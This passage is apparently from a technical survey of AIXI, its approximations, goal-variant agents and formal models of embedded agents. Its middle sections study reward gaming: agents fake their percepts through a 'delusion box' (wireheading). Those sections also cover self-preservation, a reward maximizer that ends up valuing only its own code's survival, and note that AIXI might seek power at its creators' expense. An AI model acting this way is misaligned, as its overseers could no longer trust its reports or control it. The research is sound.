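A referee suggested another reply, in which someone adopts the uncomputable prior as their real one and treats an approximation as a calculator for estimating its values. Neth accepts that this would avoid the problem, but doubts that a person or a machine can have an uncomputable prior. He finds it plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable one. A defender might say that the ideal concerns what agents should believe, whatever they can represent. This position is consistent, but if it is right, the convergence of ideal priors gives no assurance about the systems that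 anyone builds.

The dilemma depends on the order in which data and computation grow. If we hold the data fixed and let computing time grow without limit, each approximation reaches its own universal predictor. If we then let the data grow, those predictors approach one another. A real system never completes the first step. Its data and computing time grow together, by a rule its builders can program, so it is a single computable predictor and there is a sequence it fails to predict.

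How much this matters in practice depends on which sequences a good approximation misses. Putnam's recipe requires running the predictor at every step, so the sequences it produces are no likelier to arise in nature than the environments that defeat any deterministic agent. Two good approximations should agree about any pattern that both have time to find, but a simple pattern can still be hard to find. A good encryption program and its key may together be short, yet a predictor that can't try every key will treat the output as noise. If another predictor's machine makes that key easy to reach, their predictions could differ permanently. Competitors and adversaries also have reasons to produce data that a particular system can't predict.

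Neth points out that none of this troubles a subjective Bayesian, who never expected agreement without shared assumptions.

### Two approximations and their choices

Hutter's AIXItl, an early approximation of AIXI from his 2000 paper, considers policies of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. It accepts only those for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their expected reward, and each cycle it follows the one with the highest estimate. Its builder has to choose *l*, *t*, a limit on the length of proofs and a set of axioms. The estimates concern reward under the universal mixture, so AIXItl also depends on the choice of reference machine and inherits any dogma in the resulting prior.

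MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, replaces the universal mixture with a far smaller one. Its hypotheses are trees that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, and smaller trees get more weight. The builder also has to choose how far ahead the agent plans, and limiting the hypotheses to these trees is a strong inductive bias. For example, a very short program can print the sequence 0, 1, 00, 11, 000, 111 and so on, in which the runs keep getting longer. But a tree that looks back 32 bits can't distinguish the fortieth 0 in a run from the fiftieth, so it never learns when a long run will end.

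AIXItl has the stronger theoretical guarantee, but it gains little from more computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. Because each extra bit of program length doubles AIXItl's work, it could then consider policies only about 33 bits longer, which is roughly four characters of text. Useful systems have to search more selectively, in ways their designers choose.

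### Is it still a useful ideal?

Solomonoff called his theory "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems" even though nobody can compute it. Sterkenburg compares this with ideal epistemology, in which philosophers study standards of rationality that no human could meet but that people might approximate. Some machine-learning researchers similarly approximate Solomonoff's predictor by limiting the number of steps each program may run. This makes the predictor computable, and raising the limit brings it closer to the original. A few train neural networks to imitate the result. On this view, machine learning looks as if it has gradually approached the ideal as resources have increased. Leike and Hutter defend uncomputable models like Solomonoff's as answers to how learning can be solved in theory.

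Sterkenburg points out that any program approximates the ideal on some reference machine, so this picture has no content as a description of the field. He also finds it very weak as advice to researchers. The distinctive merit of Solomonoff's predictor is that it learns every computable pattern, and every approximation loses that ability. The theory also doesn't indicate which approximations will do better in the short run. That leaves only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He argues that it doesn't help to add that simpler hypotheses should get more weight, because every computable predictor favours what is short in some code.

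He also questions why the ideal should be this particular uncomputable predictor. Solomonoff's mixture includes programs that may stop partway through a sequence, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. This shortfall comes with making the prior lower semicomputable. Anyone who already accepts an ideal that no program can follow could instead choose a mixture of ordinary computable probability distributions, which also learns every computable pattern and whose probabilities add up to 1. The hypothesis class therefore has to be chosen before the reference machine.

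These criticisms are much stronger against AIXI as a recipe than against AIXI as an upper bound. Theorems about the uncomputable agent still apply to everything below it, including the result that even unlimited computation doesn't correct a dogmatic prior. But an upper bound on scores doesn't determine how the systems below it behave, so it doesn't show that capable systems approach a single agent in their behaviour.

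A theorem could settle the question in the ideal's favour by showing that approximations built on different machines, with computing time that grows with their data, agree on every pattern likely to occur unless an adversary constructs it. If two powerful approximations still disagreed widely on ordinary data, however much of it they shared, that would count heavily against the ideal.

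## Reward, knowledge or outcomes: what the ideal agent maximizes

AIXI is at the top of the Legg–Hutter scale because the scale counts reward and nothing else. Another agent could have the same beliefs, plan in the same way and pursue a different goal. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), describe a family of such agents with one equation. Each agent takes the action with the highest value, and the value of a history *h* at time *t* is

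$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a \sum_o \xi(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

Here the utility function *u* gives every possible history a number, and *w* is how much the agent cares at time *t* about the moment when *h* ends. The agent maximizes over actions *a* and averages over percepts *o*, weighted by the universal mixture ξ, as in AIXI's equation. If *u*(*h*) is the latest reward, the agent is AIXI.

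Other choices of *u* give different agents. Ring and Orseau consider a goal-seeker, which gets utility 1 the first time its observations meet some condition, and a prediction-seeker, which gets 1 each time it correctly predicts its next percept. A third kind of agent tries to learn as much as it can.

### Agents that seek knowledge

AIXI needs somebody or something to supply its rewards. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, wanted an agent that could do without a teacher and would simply explore its world as well as possible. He described it as "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Its utility is higher for histories that the mixture considered unlikely:

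$$u(h) = -\xi(h) \quad\text{or}\quad u(h) = -\log \xi(h)$$

The agent learns a lot from a surprising history because such a history rules out many environments. Ring and Orseau's version counts this utility only at a fixed distance in the future, so the agent can accept uninformative steps now to learn more later.

This surprise-seeker works well if every environment on its list is deterministic. Such an environment gives each percept a probability of 0 or 1, so the agent is surprised only when it didn't know which environment it was in. In an environment with real chance, even an agent that knows all the probabilities will be surprised. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore studied an information-seeker, whose utility is the reduction in its uncertainty about which environment is the true one:

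$$u = \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\text{before}}) - \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\text{after}})$$

Ent is the entropy of the agent's probabilities for the environments, a measure of how unsure the agent is. It is zero if one environment has all the weight and 1 bit if two have half each.

The box with two buttons shows the difference. The agent gave 80% probability to the Left world, where the light is green one time in ten, and 20% to the Right world, where it is green nine times in ten. Suppose the agent can now spend each cycle watching either the light or a screen that shows the result of a fair coin toss.

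| | Coin screen | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise | 1 bit | 0.83 bits |
| Part due to chance | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Part due to uncertainty about the world | 0 | 0.36 bits |

The surprise-seeker compares the figures in the first row and watches the screen. It will keep watching the screen forever, because a light with two colours can never offer more than 1 bit of expected surprise. The information-seeker compares the figures in the last row and watches the light. A green light would leave it less sure than before, but a red one would leave it almost certain, and on average it gains information. After enough lights it knows which world it is in and has nothing more to learn from either source.

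Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), attribute the failure to the mixture ξ. A percept can have an intermediate probability under ξ either because the agent is unsure which environment is true or because the true environment is noisy, and a utility that uses only ξ doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Unlike AIXI, knowledge-seekers don't have to give up reward to explore, because exploring is their only goal. Leike and Hutter report that both kinds are strongly asymptotically optimal, with respect to their own utility, in all deterministic computable environments. Orseau and colleagues proved that the information-seeker learns to predict the results of even the actions it doesn't take. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where there would be little left to learn. BayesExp follows the information-seeker's policy during its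 bursts of exploration.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau then asked what their agents would do if they had a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its percepts before receiving them. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action, which goes to an inner environment, and a short program, which the box applies to the percepts that environment sends back. The program can also leave the percepts unchanged. Ring and Orseau present their conclusions as arguments, not full proofs.

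The reward maximizer programs the box to show a reward of 1 in every cycle. It does so as soon as its probability that the box works exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the average reward it expects without the box. If *r* is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

The goal-seeker is even easier to tempt into faking its observations, because its utility halves with each cycle of delay. If three faked observations would satisfy its goal and achieving the goal honestly takes ten actions, a 1 in 128 chance that the faking will work is enough. The prediction-seeker feeds itself a simple repeating sequence, which it then predicts without error.

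The surprise-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It gains nothing from watching the output of a program it wrote itself, and while the box is on, it can't learn about the inner environment, where the remaining surprises are.

The reward maximizer can fake its reward and leave the rest of each percept intact, so it still sees the world. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simple case where the code can only stay intact or turn into that of a simpleton, they argue that the best reward maximizer acts exactly like an agent that values only the survival of its own code. It gets a reward of 1 whenever its code is intact, so the reward's original purpose no longer affects its behavior. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a harder problem, because they must block out the world to benefit from the box and watch the world to protect themselves.

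Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general AI. The coin screen weakens their case, because a surprise-seeker in a noisy world can spend its life watching noise, which is as pointless as faking its reward. The information-seeker avoids both problems, but people who build an AI usually want it to do something other than learn.

### Scoring the world instead of the percepts

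Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) offers a remedy that could serve many goals. Hibbard noticed that his motives depend more on what he believes about the world than on what he sees. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and that belief satisfied his wish for them to be happy. A view of happy dogs would be worthless to him if he knew it was fake.

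His agent first finds the program *q* that best explains its history, balancing fit against length. It then scores the internal states that *q* may have gone through:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Each *z* is a possible history of those internal states. If the model gives the dogs a 90% chance of being happy, and happiness scores 1 and unhappiness 0, the utility is 0.9.

Hibbard tests this on a tiny world of three true-or-false variables. The agent sees two of them and earns utility by guessing the third. The variables follow a fixed rule, except that one of them has a 1% chance in each cycle of taking the wrong value. If the agent observes the world directly, it can always guess correctly, because the hidden variable copies the value that a visible one had a cycle earlier. If it uses a delusion box, it can't see the errors, and they accumulate. Its guesses would be right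 72% of the time after about 70 cycles and little better than chance after 350. The agent doesn't use the box, because the box offers no gain in utility to make up for this loss.

The argument depends on the 1% of randomness. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned the whole rule no longer needs to make observations, so it loses nothing by deceiving itself.

The designers also have to know something about the world in advance. An instruction to keep John Smith healthy is useful only if part of the agent's learned model matches the description of John Smith. Otherwise, the agent fails or keeps searching. A later defence of the approach, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), accepts that errors in the learned model become errors in the utility, and adds that these errors can cause worse failures than self-deception.

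*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the stronger objection that some utility functions over states directly favour self-delusion, so scoring states doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay honest. Wireheading is the usual name for this kind of cheating, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains. Hibbard answered that his functions differ in spirit from the ones in that argument. His examples show that some agents refuse the box, but he doesn't claim a proof for any broad class.

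### The value of no longer existing

A utility function must also cover histories that end. Because no algorithm can weed out every program that stops, the universal mixture's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate that it is about to die. As in the anvil debate, a reward maximizer counts death as zero reward.

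In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy gains equally. But an agent that can die collects the extra amount only while it lives, and the value of death stays at zero, so adding a constant can reverse the agent's preferences.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with a safe button and a risky one. The safe button gives a reward of 1. The risky button gives 2, but each press has a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Rewards in successive cycles have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The expected value is 1 for always pressing the safe button and 2/3 for always pressing the risky one.

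If we subtract 1 from both rewards, the safe button gives a reward of 0 and is worth 0, while the risky button is worth 1/3, so the agent takes the risk to get the reward. If both buttons give a reward of −2, the agent takes the risk to reach the ending, because pressing the safe button forever is worth −2 and pressing the risky one is worth −2/3.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this to control an agent. If its rewards were negative, the agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They admit that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself would be hard.

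### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops may just have nothing more to predict. On that view, the missing probability represents complete ignorance about what comes next, and one has to choose a rule for acting despite it. They examine a pessimistic rule based on the Choquet integral, from the theory of imprecise probability. It fills in the missing part of each history with the worst possible continuation and then calculates the expected utility.

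For rewards that are never negative and include 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so the two readings give every policy the same value. They come apart in the example with the two buttons, where the lowest reward is 1:

| Reward: safe, risky | Always safe | Always risky, if missing means death | Always risky, if missing means ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
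| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −2, −1 | −2 | −0.33 | −1.67 |

In the first row, the two readings recommend different buttons. Under the ignorance reading, the risky button is better by 1/3 in every row, because adding a constant shifts the worst continuation along with the other rewards.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Another option is to ignore the programs that have stopped and rescale the probabilities of the rest, as Solomonoff did. Missing probability also causes problems for agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. Leike and Hutter describe two deterministic environments that only one action can tell apart, and show that an agent that seeks surprise may not try to find out which one it is in if the probabilities aren't rescaled.

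### Is the goal only a parameter?

A defender of the single ideal can accept all of these agents by arguing that the ideal is the procedure they share. Each agent weighs every computable environment, updates on the evidence and plans for the highest expected utility, and the goal is an input to this procedure. Ring and Orseau support this view when they say that their agents differ only in their utility and horizon functions. Aslanides and colleagues found that, in their software, changing the utility function was enough to turn a Bayesian reward maximizer into a knowledge-seeker.

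Wyeth and Hutter develop the idea furthest. Their version of AIXI can use any continuous utility function over finite and infinite histories, where continuous means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. They count Orseau's knowledge-seekers as special cases. They prove that continuity guarantees a best policy, and give an example without continuity in which no policy is best. A button gives a reward of 1 − 1/*t* when the agent first presses it in cycle *t*, and nothing afterwards, so a patient agent always does better by waiting one more cycle. Part of their motive is safety. AIXI might seek power at its creators' expense to get reward, so they want a version whose goals people can specify.

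The procedure is the same for the reward maximizer, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker; only *u* differs.

The surprise-seeker's utility contains ξ, so its reference machine affects its preferences as well as its beliefs. Two surprise-seekers with different machines might make identical predictions and still prefer different futures.

An information-seeker's choices depend on how the mixture ξ is written, as well as on the probabilities it assigns. Two fair coin tosses can be modeled as a single random process or as an equal mixture of the four possible fixed lists of results. AIXI makes the same choices either way, because the probabilities of its percepts are the same. An information-seeker learns nothing from the tosses if its prior contains the random process, but it learns one bit from each toss if its prior contains the four lists, which gives it a reason to watch the screen.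 Its designer therefore has to decide what counts as noise, which AIXI's definition doesn't require.

Hibbard's agent differs more from AIXI. It relies on the most probable program instead of the whole mixture, follows a separate training utility until its model is good enough, and needs a method for matching descriptions to parts of that model. He argued that his result also holds for an agent that mixes several models, so the first change may be optional. The matching is necessary, because without it the utility function doesn't refer to anything.

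The pessimistic rule for missing probability plans for the worst case, but Wyeth and Hutter show that one can rewrite it as ordinary expected utility by giving each unfinished history the utility of its worst continuation. The reverse isn't always possible, because some ways of valuing death don't correspond to any such rule.

So the reply holds only in a weaker form than its defenders need. All of these agents share a way of forming beliefs and, for the most part, a way of planning. But besides the reference machine, someone has to specify the goal, how to treat endings and sometimes how to separate noise from knowledge. The Legg–Hutter scale doesn't rank the resulting agents fairly either, because it counts only reward, and a perfect information-seeker may score badly on it. Using a separate scale for each goal would give a separate best agent for each. Knowing that a system was close to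 one of these ideals wouldn't tell us whether it would fake its percepts, press the risky button or watch the light.

A single procedure would suffice if someone proved that every worthwhile goal can be pursued with the same beliefs and planning rule, and also found a principled way to interpret missing probability. That would still not determine which goal, if any, the ideal agent has.

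## Rival formal models of agents inside their world

An agent built on AIXI's equation, whether it seeks reward or knowledge, is harder to compute than any world it considers, so none of its hypotheses contains a second agent of the same kind. When two such agents share a world, the theorem that an agent's predictions converge on the truth doesn't apply, and neither agent can count on learning what the other will do. Some researchers try to solve this problem by widening AIXI's hypotheses, and others by replacing its way of forming beliefs.

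### The grain-of-truth problem

Economists met the difficulty before AI researchers did. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule. They proved that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof assumes that each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use.

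This condition is hard to meet. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies the other might use, and each works out the best reply to that list. If the first player's best reply isn't on the second player's list, the second can add it. But the longer list may change the second player's best reply to one that the first player's list lacks, and adding that starts the cycle again. To avoid this, the players need a list that already contains the best replies to itself.

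Such lists exist for simple cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always scores higher for the player who does it, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes Kalai and Lehrer's list for the repeated version. Every strategy on it cooperates until some chosen round or until either player defects, and then defects forever. If one player is almost sure that the other will start defecting in round 10, the best plan may be to start in round 9, and that strategy is also on the list. But the list covers only this game, and none of its strategies returns to cooperating after a defection.

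Matching pennies is a harder case, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If both could predict each other with certainty, one would always match and the other would always differ, but both can't happen at once. Later theorems by John Nachbar, and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, suggested that no large and interesting list could work.

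### Joint AIXI

The most direct repair for AIXI is to let it predict its own actions. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, were apparently the first to analyse it in detail. Their joint AIXI gives Solomonoff's predictor *M* the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts, as though one program had printed all of it. The probability of the next percept is then

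$$\frac{M(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)}{M(a_1e_1\ldots a_t)}$$

and the agent plans with these probabilities as AIXI does. Its own actions now count as evidence about its world. If one hypothesis gave a 90% chance to the action the agent has just taken and another gave it 10%, the action alone multiplies the odds between them by nine.

Joint AIXI is still harder to compute than its hypotheses, so none of them generates its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their test world, the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Using an earlier theorem about Solomonoff's predictor, they prove that for some infinite sequences of actions the predictor never settles on this rule. Its probability for the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often.

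AIXI's ordinary mixture can't fail in this way, because its prior weight for the copying world limits its total log loss on the rewards, whatever actions the agent takes. The joint predictor's loss on the rewards can grow without limit.

Normalization, which rescales the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1, removes the failure. If the predictor gives 0.60 to the right reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, normalization divides both by 0.61, giving the right reward 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalized predictor's probability for the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment that never stops, even if an adversary chooses the actions. So the failure in the copying world comes from missing probability, not from a lasting belief in the wrong reward. An agent that treated missing probability as a risk of death would keep expecting to die in a harmless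 world.

These theorems don't settle how joint AIXI actually behaves. The harmful action sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that the agent may never produce one when it chooses its own actions. The positive result doesn't cover environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it can be extended to them. It also lacks the fast convergence that AIXI's own mixture guarantees along the path the agent takes.

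### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

Another repair widens the set of hypotheses to include worlds that contain the agent. It uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as which programs halt. But a program that consults a halting oracle may itself run forever, and detecting that takes a stronger oracle, and so on for each stronger oracle. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this regress with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

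Each question has the form "Is the probability that program *T* outputs 1 on input *x* greater than *p*?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

That last rule prevents a paradox. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine itself is more than 50% likely to output 1, then does the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would always be wrong. The oracle must therefore answer at random, which the rule allows only when the machine's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 50%. Since the machine outputs 1 whenever the oracle answers no, the oracle must answer yes half the time. If the machine asks about a threshold of 30% instead, the oracle must answer yes 70% of the time.

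Putnam's method for defeating a predictor was also to ask for its prediction and do the opposite. This fails here because the machine can't find out in advance how the oracle's coin will land.

The proof that reflective oracles exist uses a generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, the theorem John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria. A program can use the oracle to estimate the probability that any other program gives a particular output. Each question halves the range of possible values, so ten questions narrow it to about one part in a thousand.

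The oracle also helps an agent choose between actions, even when they have equal value. Suppose pressing left has value 0.7 and pressing right has value 0.4. The agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability one half plus half the difference, or 0.65, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The oracle answers yes, so the agent presses left. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer either way, and either button is fine. The best policy for any environment in the enlarged class is therefore a program with access to the oracle, so a world containing several such agents also belongs to the class. Researchers call the resulting agent reflective AIXI.

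In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so reflective AIXI has an anytime algorithm. Nobody has shown this for exact AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so the theory doesn't show how it would treat improvements to itself.

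### Learning to play against equals

Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Their list of strategies contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all computable strategies and best replies to beliefs spread over the whole list. In a repeated game with known payoffs, Bayesian players with such beliefs eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

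In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time. This is surprising, because a Bayesian player never does better by tossing a coin than by picking whichever side looks better. Foster and Young had objected that if nature adds a tiny random amount to each payoff, the two sides almost never have exactly the same value, so the players never randomize. They then either become predictable and lose or fail to predict each other.

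Wyeth and colleagues answer that their list is countable, so it can't accommodate payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers. Some programs also run forever without an output, and the probabilities the oracle must still assign to them can be set to make the two sides of the coin exactly equal in value. Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every randomizing strategy, the list contains a deterministic one that imitates it closely enough. That assumption fails here because one strategy on the list goes through all programs in turn and does the opposite of what each is likely to do according to the oracle.

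The result for unknown games is broader. The players start without knowing the rules, or even that other players exist, and each uses Thompson sampling over all the worlds that programs with the oracle can generate. For every computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within any chosen margin of the best reply approaches 1, and the strategies are limit computable. There is no bound on how long this takes, and Thompson sampling can still destroy an agent by exploring recklessly. The proof also needs prior weights that sum to exactly 1, and the usual 2⁻ᴷ weights do not.

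All players must consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, but suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

### What the oracle is free to decide

A variation on the contrary machine shows how much depends on the shared oracle. Two cars meet on a narrow road, and both run the same program. The program asks the oracle whether it is more than 50% likely to steer left, and steers left if so. The oracle is correct if it always answers yes, because the program then always steers left, and also if it always answers no, because the program then always steers right. Answering yes half the time is also consistent, but the cars then collide half the time.

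The program queries the oracle only about itself, and Wyeth and colleagues prove that any consistent set of answers about such a self-contained group of programs can be extended to a complete reflective oracle. So these cars keep left under some reflective oracles and right under others, and in either case each car does the best it can given what the other does.

A reflective oracle may assign any output probabilities to a program that loops forever, so every probability distribution, computable or not, is in some reflective oracle's class, though no single class contains them all. Every class contains all the computable distributions, but Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether the classes have any others in common.

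### Agents that predict themselves

Planning far ahead is expensive, and an agent could instead predict its own future behaviour. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023 on this principle. It keeps the mixture ξ over environments and adds a mixture ζ over policies, one of which might be its own. After a history *h* it takes the action

$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_a V_\xi^\zeta(ha)$$

where the value is what it expects from taking *a* and then behaving as ζ predicts. MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and Atari games, is similar in that it learns to predict the results of its own search.

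Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead at first. The agent always improves on its predicted behaviour by one step, and as ζ learns this, the predicted future includes that improvement. Improving on the new prediction by another step amounts to planning two steps ahead. Catt and colleagues gave conditions under which this process ends in AIXI's behaviour. One condition is that the agent's own policy be on its list of policies. They had no example that met this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues supply one by giving the policies access to a reflective oracle.

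Another condition is that the agent's opinion of its future self must not be much lower after untried actions than after its usual ones. Catt and colleagues expected this to hold for all reasonable classes, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves that with a construction based on dogmatic priors. For example, suppose one door gives a reward of 0.5 forever, and behind another is a button that gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses it at once. If the agent is 99% sure it wouldn't press the button, it values the second door at no more than about 0.01, so it stays with the first and never finds out that it would have pressed. An agent that planned two steps ahead would choose the second door. Planning any fixed number of steps ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, but extending the horizon without limit over time does.

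### One mixture over whole universes

Self-AIXI still separates its beliefs about itself from its beliefs about its environment. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* use a single mixture over universes, which are programs that generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. These agents resemble joint AIXI, but an oracle ensures that their hypotheses include universes containing such agents.

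When an agent uses a single mixture over whole universes, what it learns about itself also tells it about other agents. Suppose that describing an agent takes 1,000 bits. Describing two copies of it takes those 1,000 bits plus an instruction to reuse them, while describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits. A simplicity prior therefore gives more weight to universes with similar agents, so an agent's own choice is evidence about what the others will choose. Whether it should act on that evidence is a question for decision theory.

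The mixture must also give every possible history a nonzero probability, a requirement called a grain of uncertainty. This avoids the division by zero faced by the agent choosing between the $5 and $10 bills. Including one purely random universe among the hypotheses is enough to meet the requirement.

The framework can use either a reflective oracle or a new kind of oracle, which answers whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability greater than *p* of being 1 after a given history. The programs in the mixture may consult the new oracle, even though it describes the mixture they belong to, and a consistent oracle provably exists for every prior of the usual type. Programs that never finish contribute nothing to its predictions, which removes the arbitrary element in reflective oracles. However, all agents must share one prior, and each can ask the oracle only a limited number of questions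 before it acts. They can't plan over an infinite future, so they use approximate plans that grow longer and more accurate.

Groups of these agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. Its beliefs about actions that nobody takes can still be wrong. It is also unknown whether a given prior determines a single oracle of the new kind.

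### The agent as bits on a tape

Orseau and Ring had already gone further in 2012 with space-time embedded intelligence. In their most extreme version, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The ideal agent is the program, within some length limit, that leads to the highest expected utility once placed on the tape. The universe may overwrite or copy these bits, so an anvil could destroy the agent itself.

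Their paper defines the best agent but proves no theorem about how it would learn. Whoever uses the definition must choose a prior over universes, a utility function and a limit on the program's length. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but think it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Their criticism seems right with respect to guidance, because the definition specifies a best program without describing anything the program would do.

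### Beliefs without a universal mixture

An agent inside its world also can't work out all the consequences of what it knows. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, deals with this limit by setting prices for mathematical statements, as in a betting market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%. A theorem-proving program gradually settles some of the statements. The traders are all the programs that run reasonably fast, and the prices must not let any of them make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

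Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable procedure can set such prices, though it is far too slow to use. It lists all the traders, gives each a limited budget, and each day looks for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. These prices approach 1 for every statement that the theorem prover eventually proves. They also become sensible long before a proof is found. For example, the price of "the trillionth digit of π is a 7" should be about 0.10 until someone has time to compute the digit.

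Logical induction handles self-reference much as reflective oracles do. If a statement is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, its price tends to 50 cents, and the outcome then depends on differences too small for a trader to exploit. But the theory covers only beliefs, so an agent still needs a rule for action. The designer is also free to choose the traders' order and budgets.

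Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which she began to publish with Alexander Appel in 2020, drops the requirement that some hypothesis describe the world completely. A hypothesis may be a set of probability distributions, so it can predict that the left button gives a reward of 1 on even days and leave odd days unspecified. The agent plans for the worst distribution in the set, as in the pessimistic rule for missing probability. In this example it can secure an average reward of at least one half, even if odd days depend on something too complicated for it to model. The theorems show that, if a class of hypotheses is learnable, the agent eventually does about as well as any true partial hypothesis in the class guarantees.

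Infra-Bayesianism suits an agent much smaller than its world, but somebody has to choose the partial hypotheses and their weights, and its pessimism may lose the agent rewards that a bolder agent would get. Kosoy's later extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, drops the agent's privileged viewpoint. Its hypotheses concern which computations the universe runs, including the agent's own program. A known difficulty is that the theory can't express a preference for a computation not to take place, such as one that amounts to suffering.

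### Do any two of these agents agree?

| Model | Hypotheses | Computability | Main result | Free choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Programs that print actions and percepts | Harder than its hypotheses | Learns deterministic worlds once normalized | Reference machine |
| Reflective AIXI | Programs with a reflective oracle | Limit computable for some oracles | Players approach best replies in unknown games, using Thompson sampling | Oracle, prior |
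| Self-AIXI | Policies and environments, separately | Limit computable with a suitable oracle and priors | Becomes AIXI under conditions that can fail | Two priors, oracle |
| Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence | Whole universes, agent included | Uncomputable | Agents reach a subjective embedded equilibrium | Prior, oracle, coding of actions |
| Space-time embedded intelligence | Universes with the agent on the tape | Finite agent, but no general way to find the best | None; a definition | Prior, utility, length limit |
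| Logical induction | Fast trading programs | Computable but very slow | No trader profits without limit at limited risk | Traders' order and budgets, axioms |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Sets of distributions | Depends on the class | Secures what a true partial hypothesis guarantees | Hypotheses, prior |

Some agreement is provable, mostly about prediction. Two reflective agents with different oracles both give weight to every computable environment, so if they observe the same history in one, their predictions along that history converge, as those of ordinary universal predictors do. Two logical inductors with the same theorem prover agree in the limit on every statement it proves or refutes. In the limit, a logical inductor also gives every bit sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it, so it learns whatever that predictor learns.

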